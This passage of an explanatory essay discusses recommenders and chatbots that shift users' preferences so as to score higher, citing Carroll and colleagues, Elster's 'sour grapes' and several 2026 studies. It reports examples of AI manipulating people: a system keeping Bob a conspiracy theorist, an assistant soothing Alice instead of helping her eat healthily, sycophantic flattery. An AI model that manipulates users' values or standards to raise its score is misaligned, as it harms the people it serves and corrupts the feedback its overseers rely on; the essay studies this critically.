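Carroll and colleagues show that the initial rule can go wrong, even though it looks safest in this example. In one of their examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the designers record his preferences, a system following the initial rule would aim to keep him that way. If he later gave up those beliefs on his own, the system would try to restore them.

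The rule also does not prevent the system from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system serving his initial ambition would talk him into writing poetry and keep him at it while he was miserable.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the unambiguous-benefit rule, is the most cautious. It avoids harm by the standards of any of a person's possible selves, so the possibility that one reader will come to hate the app's articles could be enough to rule them out, however much she likes them now.

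### Sour grapes and acquired tastes

Philosophers discussed wants that adjust to circumstances long before recommenders existed. The philosopher Jon Elster called them *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The book is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the fable to argue against the view that a society should simply satisfy people's wants as far as it can. On that view, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he no longer wants them.

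The news reader resembles the fox in that she has come to want what is on offer. But nobody shaped the fox's taste for their own benefit, whereas the app scores higher because her taste changed. Her case also differs from value capture, because she does not use a simplified number in her own reasoning and may never see the ratings total.

The news reader's figures are not enough to conclude that B wrongs her or that her original standard should decide. Suppose a music service plays jazz to a listener who prefers pop. She rates the first ten evenings at 0.3 each, then learns to hear what the musicians are doing and rates the next 90 at 0.9. By her original taste, the 100 evenings are worth 30, and pop would have been worth 60. These figures are the same as the news reader's, yet most people would think the listener had gained something. Carroll and colleagues say of their own examples that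 a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. They add that changing people may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

If the listener's original taste were treated as the true value, Goodhart's law would apply to policy B, but her love of jazz would also count as an error, as happened with the stricter definition of democracy. A more accurate record of her satisfaction wouldn't correct that.

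Elster suggested that adaptation and learning differ in what happens when circumstances change back. If the fox could reach the grapes, he would probably want them again, whereas someone who has learned from experience will usually keep the new preference. One could test the reader this way by giving her careful articles again for a month. If she returned to her old ratings, her lower standard was probably an adaptation to what the app offered. If she didn't, she might have learned something, or she might have lost patience for long articles.

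Asking permission beforehand would help more. The listener could agree to ten evenings of jazz in the hope of coming to like it, but the reader would be less likely to agree to expect less from the news. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily, and it soothes her worries about her health instead. She ends up content with her fast food and approves of what the assistant did, though the prospect would have horrified her at the start.

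### Evidence from people who use AI

To show that policy B occurs in practice, a study would have to find that a system changed people's standards, that the change raised the system's score, and that training favoured the behaviour for that reason. Recent experiments provide some evidence for the first of these and very little for the other two.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that chatbots can change what people value. It found that short conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral values, and that the shifts persisted. But the researchers intended the chatbot to persuade, so the study doesn't show that a system would start changing people's values because doing so raised its score.

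Two other studies are closer to ordinary use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in experiments that people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect might have been brief. The researchers set out to address this problem in a month-long experiment with OpenAI.

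*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks. Its title states the main finding about sycophantic chatbots, which flatter and agree with their users. Of these results, this one comes closest to a changed standard. If it holds up, though, people were judging each other more harshly, whereas the news reader became more lenient towards the app. Either change could benefit a chatbot by making it look better by comparison.

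Ratings that rise over time are hard to interpret. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it, whether or not it was personalised. They might have lowered their standards or learned to ask it better questions. Having them rate the same answers in the first and last sessions would have helped separate these explanations.

The rest is mostly theory and conjecture. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' moods to get more "likes", but offer no evidence for it. Carroll and colleagues say that flattery by chatbots and clickbait in recommenders are what their model would predict. A simpler explanation for both is that people already liked flattery and exciting headlines. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) discuss systems that change the behaviour they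 learn from, with recommenders as the standard example, but consider the research too preliminary for their main argument.

There is therefore little evidence that deployed systems lower their users' standards in order to score higher. That may be partly because of what developers measure. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals can change considerably over months of use, while most methods for training and evaluating language models don't allow for changing preferences. A company using such methods would see the news reader's ratings rise from 0.3 to 0.9 and conclude that its app had improved.
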